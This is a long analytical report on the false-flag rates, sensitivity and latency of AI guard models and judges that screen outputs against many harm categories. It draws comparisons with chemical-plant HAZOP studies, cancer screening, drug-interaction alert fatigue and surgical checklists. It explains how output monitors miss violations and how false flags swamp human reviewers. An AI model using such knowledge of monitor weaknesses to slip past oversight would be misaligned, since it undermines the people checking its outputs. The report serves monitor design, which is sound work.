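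When violations are rare, a slightly worse judge can have a much lower share of correct flags. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard model, reports an example from a test of 945 replies, 6.5 percent of which were harmful. Fifteen more false flags and one more missed harm reduced the share of correct flags from 68.9 to 56.8 percent.

Whether 293 false flags are too many depends on what the company does with them. If people review the flagged outputs at one a minute, each extra catch takes about five hours of work. If the software blocks them automatically, 293 users lose a harmless answer for each user spared a harmful one. That would be well worth it if the harmful answer involved poison, but not if it only contained mild profanity.

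### When is a category worth applying?

This comparison can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an output violates a category, *s* the judge's sensitivity, *L* the loss from a missed harm, *F* the cost of a false flag, and *k* the cost of running the check. Applying the category prevents an expected loss of *psL*. It costs *k* every time, plus an expected *fF* whenever the output is harmless. The category is worth applying if

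*psL* > (1 − *p*)*fF* + *k*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*fF* + *k*) / (*sL* + *fF*).

The table gives this threshold for a sensitivity of 90 percent, with a penalty of 1 for each false flag and 0.001 for each check.

| Loss from a missed harm | Threshold if *f* = 1% | Threshold if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 225,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |

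If a missed harm is only 20 times as bad as a false flag, a judge with a 1 percent false-flag rate should check a category only where more than one output in 1,600 violates it. A meal planner could reasonably skip profanity on these grounds. For a harm 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about one in 800,000. A company would need to examine about 2.5 million outputs and find no violations to be 95 percent confident that its rate was below this threshold. Hardly any company could do this, so judges should check severe categories almost everywhere.

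The rule requires someone to choose a value for *L*, and people will disagree about how many lost recipes are as bad as one poisoning. But that choice affects the ranking of categories less than it affects the exact thresholds. In the worked example, the 11 unlikely categories average one violation in 55,000 outputs each. They are worth applying if a missed harm is worse than about 370 false flags, which is probably true of self-harm and false of bad language.

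The rule also gives every false flag the same weight. At the one-in-800,000 threshold, the judge raises about 9,000 false flags for each violation it catches. Software can block all of those replies automatically, but a person who has to read them will probably stop paying attention long before reaching the real violation.

### False-flag rates of several rules together

Most published rates describe a judge's overall verdict, so they correspond to P rather than *f*. Beno (2026) measured both in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. He tested 22 decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and two general-purpose models. Each model judged a coding agent's proposed actions, such as running a command or sending a message, against 23 rules. These included a rule about permanently deleting data and another about reading passwords and keys.

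When each rule was a one-sentence definition, the eight best models detected 85 to 90 percent of violations and had false-flag rates of 1.2 to 2.7 percent per rule. Across all the rules, these false flags led the models to interrupt 12 to 32 percent of harmless actions. Jev, the model that Mazzoni and Failla tested on Reddit comments, had a false-flag rate of 2.49 percent per rule. If its errors had been independent across rules, it would have interrupted 44 percent of harmless actions. It actually interrupted 30.6 percent, so some of its errors evidently overlapped.

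That comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of actions. The rate per rule includes false flags on actions that broke some other rule, while the 30.6 percent covers only the 252 actions that broke none. The dataset is also synthetic and includes many harmless actions written to look dangerous, such as a trial run of a deletion. Agents doing routine work would probably trigger fewer false flags.

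### Everyday requests and sensitive ones

Guard models raise far fewer false alarms on everyday requests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 11 (1.4 percent) of 805 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. If it was applying 14 categories with independent errors, each category had a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

The next table repeats the worked example with different values of *f*, still assuming 90 percent sensitivity and independent errors. Jev's lower rate comes from a test in which Beno added examples to the rules.

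| False-flag rate per category | Basis | False flags per extra violation caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Llama Guard on everyday requests | 61 |
| 0.5% | Assumed in the worked example | 293 |
| 0.83% | Jev, rules with examples | 474 |
| 2.49% | Jev, one-sentence rules | 1,246 |

The number of false alarms for each extra harm caught varies about twentyfold, so a company can't decide between checking every category and checking only the relevant ones without measuring its own judge on its own traffic.

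False alarm rates rise sharply when harmless text resembles harmful text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, of which 35,938 were labeled safe. The models flagged between 7 and 54 percent of the safe texts, a range calculated from the paper's figures for sensitivity and the share of flags that were correct.

Those figures overstate the problem. All the safe texts came from one collection, and they counted as safe if their automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or less out of 1. Almost four fifths of them scored above 0.3, so many were presumably borderline, and a judge may have been right to flag them.

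Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested three of the same models on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, PHTest and the hardest thousand prompts of OR-Bench. Their company is developing a competing guard model, so it had an interest in finding high false alarm rates for the others. The table combines both teams' results. Its third column counts only texts with a toxicity score of 0.3 or less.

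| Guard model | Violations caught (Harsh and colleagues) | Safe texts flagged | Clearly safe texts flagged | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench hard prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 25% | 24% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20b) | 25% | 7% | 3% | 18% | 91% |

A model's false-flag rate varies between studies, so a company can't simply copy a published rate into the formula. The gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged the fewest safe texts in one study and the most OR-Bench prompts in the other, perhaps partly because the two teams gave it different policies. ShieldGemma's results also varied. Harsh and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged 12 percent of safe texts and missed 55 percent of harmful ones, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, found that ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content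 much more often than they missed harm.

A benchmark's average can also hide the balance between the two kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, reports sensitivity (the share of harmful prompts caught) separately from the share of safe prompts allowed, and finds that some models do well on one by doing worse on the other. Its headline score weights three datasets equally. One has 5,083 prompts from real users and another has 450 written by hand to test for overcautious judges, so the score doesn't estimate performance on ordinary traffic. The benchmark covers users' prompts but not AI replies.

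Low false-flag rates are hard to establish with small tests. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), every decision model with at least 4 billion parameters cleared all 125 harmless prompts in a test of attack detection. Each model's true false-flag rate could still be as high as 2.9 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a category's rate is below 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false flags, although it could use the same outputs to test every category.

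Very low false-alarm rates are possible in practice. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic's safety classifiers refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. At that rate, the chatbot in the worked example would wrongly refuse about 50 of its 99,900 harmless outputs. However, Anthropic's system targets a few severe dangers, mainly weapons, and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier before refusing.

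### The time each check takes

A judge that checks every output has to be fast as well as accurate, because users often wait for its verdict. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that, on a current NVIDIA chip, a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 27 milliseconds to write a 14-token verdict and one with 4 billion took 39 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the text. The smaller model would take about 375 milliseconds to write fourteen such verdicts one after another. Running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay but require more computing capacity.

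Decision models can answer many questions in one request. Jev answered 27 questions, consisting of Beno's rules and a few extras, in a median of 120 milliseconds. This cost 46 cents per thousand requests, or less than two thousandths of a cent per question. If a false flag costs the company even ten cents, *k* is below 0.0002 on the scale used above, and false flags matter far more than computation. Other providers charge for the proposed action again with every question, so a long list can still be expensive.

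Checking a long answer four times as it is being written takes about 107 milliseconds with the smaller model, and each check could raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe text triggers an alarm at one or more steps. The checks cover much of the same text, so their errors are probably strongly correlated.

### Fourteen cancer tests

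False alarms also add up when doctors screen healthy people for several diseases. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) covers 68,436 people aged 55 to 74 in an American trial. Over three years, each person could have up to 14 tests for prostate, lung, colorectal or ovarian cancer. The researchers counted a positive result as false if doctors did not diagnose the cancer within the next three years.

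After 14 tests, the chance of at least one false positive was 60.4 percent for men and 48.8 percent for women. The chance of having an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, because of a false positive was 28.5 percent for men and 22.1 percent for women. Blocking a harmless recipe is much less serious than operating on a healthy person, but the figures show that tests with tolerable individual error rates can together give most healthy people a false alarm.

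The 14 tests were repeats of four kinds, so the results can show when errors are correlated. The next table compares what Croswell and colleagues found with what independent errors would produce, based on the false-positive rate of each kind of test the first time people had it.

| Tests | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Men, first four tests (about one of each kind) | 39.1% | 36.7% |
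| Women, first four tests (about one of each kind) | 27.2% | 26.2% |
| Men, four chest X-rays | 32.0% | 22.3% |
| Men, four PSA blood tests for prostate cancer | 19.9% | 12.9% |

Different kinds of test mostly gave false alarms to different people, so the combined risk grew almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent. Repeats of one test tended to give false alarms to the same people, and the researchers suggest this is because some healthy people have a lasting, harmless abnormality that the tests detect. An AI judge falls between the two cases, because its categories look for different things but the same model reads the same text each time. Jev's errors fit that description, since its false alarm rate of 30.6 percent was well below the 44 percent expected under independence but far above the rate for one rule.

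Some users will receive far more false flags than others, even if the average rate is very low. For example, a crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses will keep writing things that resemble violations.

Croswell and colleagues propose that guidelines weigh the benefits and risks of an entire screening program instead of assessing each test separately. This is good advice for a company that adds categories one at a time. A new category with a 1 percent false-flag rate may look harmless when tested alone but be unacceptable as the fourteenth on a list. Small differences in the rate per test also add up over a whole program. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modeled a stool test taken every two years from age 50 to 74. About 18 percent of healthy people would get a false positive if the test wrongly flagged 2 percent of them each time, and about 40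 percent would if it flagged 5 percent.

One way to keep false alarms from adding up is to use a single test for many diseases. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on a large British trial of a blood test that checks for signs of many cancers at once. In the first round, 419 of the 722 people with positive results (58 percent) had cancer. An umbrella category such as Granite Guardian's "harm" has the same advantage because it gives only one verdict, and so only one chance of a false flag. But a high share of correct flags doesn't show how many cancers, or harms, the test missed.

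### Alerts that doctors override

Too many false flags can cause human reviewers to dismiss real ones, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors override most of the warnings, often with good reason. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified further action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the alert was irrelevant or someone was already dealing with the risk.

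Doctors may also override the alerts that matter. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two American hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one hospital varied how it displayed alerts according to their severity.

| | Alerts ranked by severity | Alerts not ranked |
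|---|---|---|
| Doctors complied with any alert | 29% | 10% |
| Doctors complied with the most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Doctors complied with moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |

Doctors complied with every severe alert largely because the software used "hard stops" to prevent them from simply overriding these alerts. The result for moderate alerts is better evidence that ranking itself helps. But the study compared two hospitals rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences between their staff or patients might explain some of the gap. Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily mean better treatment, since doctors are right to override many alerts.

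Alert fatigue could cancel the benefit of checking every category. In the worked example, checking them all would send reviewers 90 real violations among about 6,860 flags, instead of 72 among about 1,560 when checking only the relevant ones. If reviewers recognized a real violation in the longer queue less than 80 percent as often as in the shorter one (72 ÷ 90 = 0.8), the company would stop fewer harms by checking every category. Nobody has measured this for AI outputs, but at the hospital that didn't rank its alerts, two thirds of the most severe ones went unheeded.

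A company can reduce the risk by applying every category and ranking the flags by severity, so that reviewers see a possible poisoning before a possible insult. A second, closer check could also remove many false flags before they reach a person.

### What stricter cutoffs cost

Another option is to keep the whole list and have the judge flag an output only when it is more confident. In the worked example, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate per category from 0.5 to about 0.11 percent to bring exhaustive review down to the 1,490 false flags of selective review. A stricter cutoff also misses more violations, and how many more depends on the judge.

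Some judges lose little sensitivity when their cutoffs are made stricter. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a method of setting cutoffs that reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false-flag rate from 4.0 to 0.8 percent while lowering its sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points. If the judge in the example had the same fivefold reduction and the same loss of sensitivity, exhaustive review would catch 84 violations with about 1,390 false flags, compared with 72 violations and 1,490 false flags for selective review. Exhaustive review with strict cutoffs catches more violations than selective review as long as its sensitivity stays above 72 percent.

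Other judges lose much more sensitivity. Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. Counting only "unsafe" would have cut false flags from 46 to 7 percent of safe texts, but also sensitivity from 84 to 47 percent. With a proportional loss, exhaustive review in the worked example would catch only about 50 violations. *ConformalGuard* describes its method's initial loss of sensitivity with GPT-4o as unacceptable. Averaging three runs brought sensitivity back to 73.2 percent with a false-flag rate of 0.5 percent, but tripled the number of calls.

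Judges that write out their reasoning may have no useful cutoff to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of one such judge's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. With false flags limited to 1 percent, the judge kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. The scores of a similar judge that gave only a label were spread out and matched its accuracy well, so its operator could choose a cutoff.

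The company could keep the normal cutoff for the 3 topical categories and use a stricter one for the other 11, reducing their false flags fivefold. If this lowers detection as much as *ConformalGuard* reports, the company would catch about 89 violations with 2,570 false flags, compared with 90 and 6,770 under the normal cutoff throughout. Strict cutoffs suit categories that are both unlikely and mild. For an unlikely but severe category, a missed violation may do more harm than all the false flags that the stricter cutoff would avoid.

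Requiring two categories to agree before blocking an output would be a mistake. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, estimates that its layers of defense would refuse 7.8 percent of legitimate queries if each could block a query alone. It instead adds each warning to a risk score, and projects that this would bring refusals below 3 percent. Combining warnings is sensible when several layers look for the same attack. But a recipe containing a poison may violate only one policy, and a judge that required two flags would pass it.

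Better rules can reduce false flags without this loss of sensitivity. Beno had two language models, neither with access to the test cases, write examples and counterexamples for each rule. With one of the two sets, Jev's sensitivity rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. Sensitivity rose in all 23 models available for the comparison, and false flags fell in 21 of them. On 16 new scenarios, Jev interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. The counterexamples presumably helped because a model given only a one-sentence rule has to guess which actions the rule covers. Beno developed the system for his own company's product, and AI models wrote and labeled the test cases, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

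## What do process-safety hazard studies show about checking every deviation?

Engineers who design chemical plants face a choice similar to that of companies using AI judges. A plant can depart from its design in thousands of ways, and the engineers can consider all of them or only those that look dangerous. In their most common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers them all, at least briefly. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, traces the method to the chemical company ICI in the early 1960s. ICI wanted a formal technique because the quality of its reviews depended too heavily on who took part. Other chemical companies adopted HAZOP after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

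### How a HAZOP works

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of five to eight people, including designers and operators, under an independent leader. The team normally meets when the design is nearly final but construction hasn't begun. It works as follows:

1. The leader divides the plant into sections, usually a length of pipe or a vessel.
2. A designer explains the design intention for the first section, such as what should flow through it, in which direction and at what temperature.
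3. The team combines a parameter, such as flow, with a guide word, such as NO, to form a deviation ("no flow").
4. Team members ask what could cause the deviation and what the consequences would be.
5. They consider whether existing safeguards are good enough. If not, they record an action and the person responsible for it, but they leave the detailed solution for later.
6. They repeat this for the other guide words, parameters and sections, and finally review the plant as a whole.

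There are seven standard guide words.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example for a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The intention fails completely | No flow |
| MORE | Too much of something | High flow |
| LESS | Too little of something | Low flow |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Contamination |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | A missing component |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Backflow |
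| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens | The wrong material |

ASEMS Online describes a hazard study of a hose that carries fuel from a tanker to another ship. For the deviation "no flow", the study team finds that a closed valve could starve the pump, damage it and cause a leak, so they recommend an automatic cut-out. For "more flow", they find that the hose could burst. The hose can withstand more than twice the pump's maximum pressure, but the team still asks for a plan to deal with spills.

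"Reverse flow" can create a fire hazard, though it looks irrelevant because the pump pushes fuel toward the receiving ship. When someone disconnects the hose, fuel can siphon back out of the ship's pipe and spill. The operator is supposed to close a valve before disconnecting the hose, and the team recommends adding a second, one-way valve.

The New South Wales guidelines describe a more dangerous case at an imaginary refinery that boils waste kerosene in a column. When the column cools after a shutdown, it sucks in air through a vent, although backflow again seems unlikely because vapor flows from the column to a condenser during operation. The air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapor at the next start-up, so the engineers decide to feed in nitrogen during shutdowns to keep the air out.

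In both examples, the hazard appears only when the equipment stops working normally. An engineer who chose guide words by picturing a running pump could easily leave out REVERSE. These are teaching examples, though, so they don't show how often checking an unlikely guide word reveals a real hazard.

### Which deviations the team pursues

A HAZOP team raises deviations exhaustively but pursues only some of them. Some combinations of parameter and guide word are meaningless. Borrelli (2015), in *HAZOP*, pairs 13 parameters with the seven guide words and leaves about four in ten of the 91 combinations blank. The team dismisses others quickly. In the refinery example, low flow into the column would make it hotter, but the equipment can withstand the heat, so the team records "Not a problem" and moves on.

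This resembles staged review of AI outputs and has the same weakness, because reviewers must be able to recognize from a quick first look what deserves a second. Primatech, an American company that sells HAZOP training and software, gives "no temperature" as an example of a meaningless combination. "As well as flow" sounds equally meaningless, but it can refer to something else happening while a liquid flows, such as a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe.

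Under the 2016 edition of the international HAZOP standard, the leader should choose the applicable combinations before the team meets, to save the experts' time. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) describes this as normal practice but advises letting the team suggest other combinations. The leader's choice resembles a company's decision about which policies apply to a product. Colleagues can challenge it before it takes effect, which they can't do when software selects categories separately for every reply.

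### What an auditor can check

A HAZOP team can record every deviation it considers or record only those that need attention, and engineers call the second method recording by exception. With a full record, an auditor can see that the team considered low flow, for example, read why it took no action and dispute the reason. With a record by exception, the auditor can't tell from the record whether the team dismissed a missing deviation or never raised it.

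The New South Wales guidelines accept recording by exception, rather than in full, in most cases because it saves clerical work and draws attention to real problems. Under the guidelines, the team should still record existing safeguards, even where no further action is necessary, because someone might otherwise remove a valve later without knowing what it was for. The team should also list the events on which it decided to take no action.

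Llama Guard records by exception, returning either "safe" or the codes of the violated categories. If it passes the poisonous meal plan, an auditor can confirm that the list included a category for toxic substances but can't tell whether the model missed the compound or misread the policy. A verdict for each category would reveal a little more. A reason for each verdict would reveal much more, for example that the judge had mistaken the compound for ordinary salt. To limit the cost, a company could keep full reasons for a random sample of replies and record the rest by exception.

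### How many hazards a HAZOP finds

Researchers have tested HAZOPs against other methods, actual accidents and second teams. Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, made all three comparisons. For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified in 51 incidents from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a databank. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazards that two companies found while competing for a British military contract, and also reports the figures for Suokas's HAZOP tests. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute describes its own trials, in which two expert teams studied the same unit.

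| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Suokas: HAZOP against other methods | Found 89% of hazards |
| Suokas: HAZOP against accidents | Found 71% |
| Suokas and Pyy: four methods against incidents | Would have found 55% of contributing factors |
| Caseley and colleagues: two teams | Each found about 85–88% of the estimated total |
| Process Improvement Institute: two teams | Each missed 5% of the major scenarios the other found |

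HAZOPs evidently find most physical hazards. The lowest figure in the table combines very different success rates. Suokas and Pyy put the methods' success at 66 percent for physical causes, 49 percent for human causes and 33 percent for causes in management and information. The lower rates for non-physical causes are unsurprising for HAZOP, whose usual parameters are ones such as flow and temperature. The figures also depend on judgments about what a study would have found, not on records of real studies.

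Caseley and colleagues estimated the number of hazards that both teams missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If the teams found *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards, with *N*₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

One team finished with 40 hazards and the other with 41, and 35 hazards appeared on both lists. The estimated total was 46.9 and the two lists together contained 46, so about one hazard was missing from both. Halfway through the project, the teams had 45 and 33 hazards with only 22 in common, which implied that about 11 were missing from both. Different auditors matched the lists each time, so part of the improvement may come from how they matched hazards.

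The formula assumes that the teams' successes are independent. If both find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, the lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The test also covered more than HAZOP, because both teams used checklists and experience from earlier projects.

Hazard analysis looks less effective in accident records. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, note that studies made after accidents commonly find that hazard analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios. Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017), in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, describe a review of 46 reports by the US Chemical Safety Board. Hazard analysis was directly relevant to 21 of the cases: nobody had done an analysis in nine, the analysis had ignored past lessons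 in eight, and the team had found no credible scenario in four.

Skipping the analysis was the most common single failing, but 12 of the 21 accidents happened even though an analysis had been done. These counts don't measure how often hazard studies fail, because the board investigates serious accidents and nobody can count the accidents that the studies prevented.

### Why teams miss hazards

Process Improvement Institute blames most missed hazards on studies that cover only some of a plant's operations. It says that clients often restrict the study to normal operation, although 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen at other times, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm's paper *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) estimates that most studies cover less than 10 percent of the hazards in those periods. The firm sells fuller studies, so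 it has an interest in this conclusion. If it is right, HAZOPs miss hazards mostly because companies don't apply the guide words to everything, rather than because the guide words are inadequate.

A team can also raise a hazard and wrongly dismiss it. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, explains that teams tend to consider an accident implausible if they have never experienced one like it, especially in a plant that has run safely for years. Dividing a plant into sections can also lead a team to miss an accident that requires a failure in each of two sections. Judging each policy separately could similarly miss a reply that is harmful only because of how two parts of it combine, if each policy directs the judge to one part.

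Fatigue makes these mistakes more likely. Primatech estimates that a section of medium complexity takes two to four hours, and a large plant has many sections. The New South Wales guidelines suggest limiting sessions to half a day because the work becomes tedious. Park, Bansod and colleagues argue that repetition makes participants less alert to the scenarios that need the most thought. These are experienced practitioners' opinions, not measurements of how many more hazards a tired team misses.

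Baybutt argues against excessively long checklists because they tire the team. He says that if a team applied one published 46-page checklist throughout a plant, repetition and exhaustion would soon remove any benefit. HAZOP avoids this by using a few general guide words instead of thousands of specific questions. According to Primatech, its seven guide words can generate any conceivable deviation if the team has fully described what the plant section is meant to do.

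That condition is easy to neglect. Primatech warns that teams often pick parameters from a checklist without thinking about the design, and that teams choosing deviations by rote from a standard set are likely to miss important ones. A team can apply every guide word and still overlook a hazard because it didn't consider the right property. Suokas likewise attributed omissions partly to the search relying on analysts' judgment rather than a fixed procedure guaranteed to find everything.

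Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other older tools rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because plants now depend so much on computers. If so, even a team that carefully checked every deviation would miss some causes.

### ExxonMobil's selective study

ExxonMobil has tried a selective HAZOP on plants that had already had full ones. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) reports that repeated full studies at the company's Fawley site in England found fewer and fewer serious risks. The company therefore introduced the "Delta HAZOP", which examines only what has changed since the last study, including gradual changes that show up in operating data.

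In the first two studies at Fawley, teams made about half as many comments as they would expect in a full study, but the risks they identified were more serious. In one, the team noticed that an alarm for excess liquid in a tower had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment. Problems with the steam supply were forcing the unit to shut down and restart two or three times a year, and each restart could overfill the tower. The team concluded that the danger arose about ten times as often as assumed in the earlier assessment. Eight towers had the same design, so this one observation led to eight "medium" risks.

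This is good evidence that a selective review can be more useful than another full one, but only under strict conditions. Before a selective review, ExxonMobil requires at least two full HAZOPs, action on nearly all of their findings, and a reliable system for controlling changes. It still alternates the two kinds of study. The full study had already identified the overfilling hazard, and the selective one corrected its estimated frequency. Kenny acknowledges that a Delta HAZOP misses whatever the previous team missed.

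### The Longford explosion

On September 25, 1998, a vessel fractured at a gas plant run by Exxon's subsidiary Esso in Longford, Victoria, Australia. The explosions and fire that followed killed two employees and injured eight. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, report that gas supplies stopped for 9 to 19 days. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* puts the cost at about 1.3 billion dollars and the number of households affected at 1.4 million.

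The vessel was in Gas Plant 1, an old part of the site, where a warm stream and a cold stream passed through the same equipment. O'Meara's *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice* summarizes the prosecution's later account of the hazard, in which the equipment would become colder than its design allowed if the warm stream stopped while the cold one continued. In HAZOP terms, "no flow" in one line causes "low temperature" in a vessel, and both are among the first deviations a team would raise.

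Esso had carried out HAZOPs on its newer units but never on Gas Plant 1. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) quotes the state's Royal Commission as finding that Esso had recognized that a study there was particularly important because of the plant's age, its modifications and changes in design standards. These reasons grew stronger over time.

Opinions differ on how likely a study would have been to find the hazard. An internal Exxon report concluded that it "might" have found it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). The Royal Commission had no doubt that a study would have revealed the relevant factors. At Esso's trial, the prosecution argued that, beyond reasonable doubt, a competent team would have found the hazard, and the jury convicted the company. Exxon had an obvious interest in the weakest conclusion, but all were reached with hindsight. The Commission's view is the most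 plausible because the hazard was so basic.

Longford is nevertheless weak evidence against checking only what seems relevant, because Esso knew the study was relevant. A selector that ranked the units by risk would probably have put Gas Plant 1 near the top. The case is better evidence against leaving a known gap unfilled. Until the explosion, Gas Plant 1 had no record of serious unresolved hazards, because nobody had looked for them. Similarly, an AI company that never tests a harm category will have no recorded violations in it.

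The Commission blamed Esso chiefly for failing to give its employees the knowledge they needed to handle the emergency, and treated the lack of hazard identification as a contributing factor. Even if a HAZOP had found the hazard, it would have helped only if managers had acted on it. One disaster also can't show how risky it is to skip a HAZOP, because it leaves out the plants that skipped one and never exploded.

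### Guide words for a list of harm categories

A HAZOP is only partly comparable to an AI judge's work. A team of six that spends three hours on one section of a plant uses 18 hours of expert time, but its findings can protect the plant for decades. An AI judge may take a fraction of a second, and its verdict applies to only one reply. Fatigue is also no reason to shorten the judge's list of harm categories, although interference between policies in one prompt may be.

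False alarms also have different consequences. Experts can dismiss a deviation raised in a HAZOP before anyone changes the plant, but software may block a reply as soon as a judge flags it. HAZOP's success therefore doesn't show that a judge should apply every category to every output.

A hazard study is more like writing the category list, which a company does once for a product and can do slowly. If the meal-planning company defined its design intention as "dinners that this user can safely cook and eat, with less sodium than usual", it could then use guide words to come up with categories.

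| Guide word | Possible deviation in the reply | Category it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No allergen warning | Undeclared allergens |
| MORE | A supplement in a dangerous dose | Overdose |
| LESS | Far too few calories | Starvation diets |
| AS WELL AS | A promise that the diet replaces medication | Medical advice |
| PART OF | Kidney beans without the instruction to boil them | Unsafe preparation |
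| REVERSE | More sodium than the user normally eats | Medical advice |
| OTHER THAN | An ingredient that isn't food | Toxic substances |

The guide word OTHER THAN leads a team to the poisonous salt substitute without anyone predicting the particular compound. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and a real team might have written "the wrong vegetable" and moved on. The company could test its list by having two teams each write one independently, then using the formula to estimate how many hazards both missed. A large estimate would suggest the list was incomplete, but a small one might mean only that the teams thought alike.

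Engineers have adapted HAZOP to new technology before. The New South Wales guidelines describe a version for computer control systems, which fail in different ways from pipes and valves. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a catalog of risk management strategies for systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis can anticipate many kinds of harm from machine-learning products, especially early in development. It concentrates on two related methods, one that starts from the possible failures of each component and one that starts from how the parts of a system control one another. It is a position paper with an illustrative example, so it doesn't establish that developers who use these methods write better lists of harms.

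Other researchers are studying the reverse, using language models to carry out hazard studies. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites a study of whether language models can automate HAZOP without human intervention, and *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a benchmark of their hazard analysis. If models can do this well, a company could repeat the guide-word exercise whenever it changed its product, at little cost and without tiring anyone. The company would still need to compare the resulting lists with later incidents, as Suokas did for human teams.

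## What does checklist research in medicine show?

Doctors and nurses often go through a checklist in a minute or two, which is closer to an AI judge's pace than the hours a HAZOP team may spend on one section of a plant. Researchers have also measured the results on many thousands of patients. But medical checklists serve different purposes. A surgical team confirms that it has taken certain precautions, a doctor making a diagnosis tries to think of more diseases, and a radiologist looks for more kinds of abnormality in an image. An AI judge's work is most like the radiologist's, because both search a finished product for things that are usually absent.

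### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before the anesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and check that no sponge is missing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and major complications by about a third.

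Many hospitals then adopted the list, and Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before 101 hospitals introduced the list with three months after. The study covered about 216,000 procedures and adjusted for differences between patients.

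| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit there, but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths. Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent. At the four hospitals in rich countries in the earlier study, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, but that change wasn't significant either.

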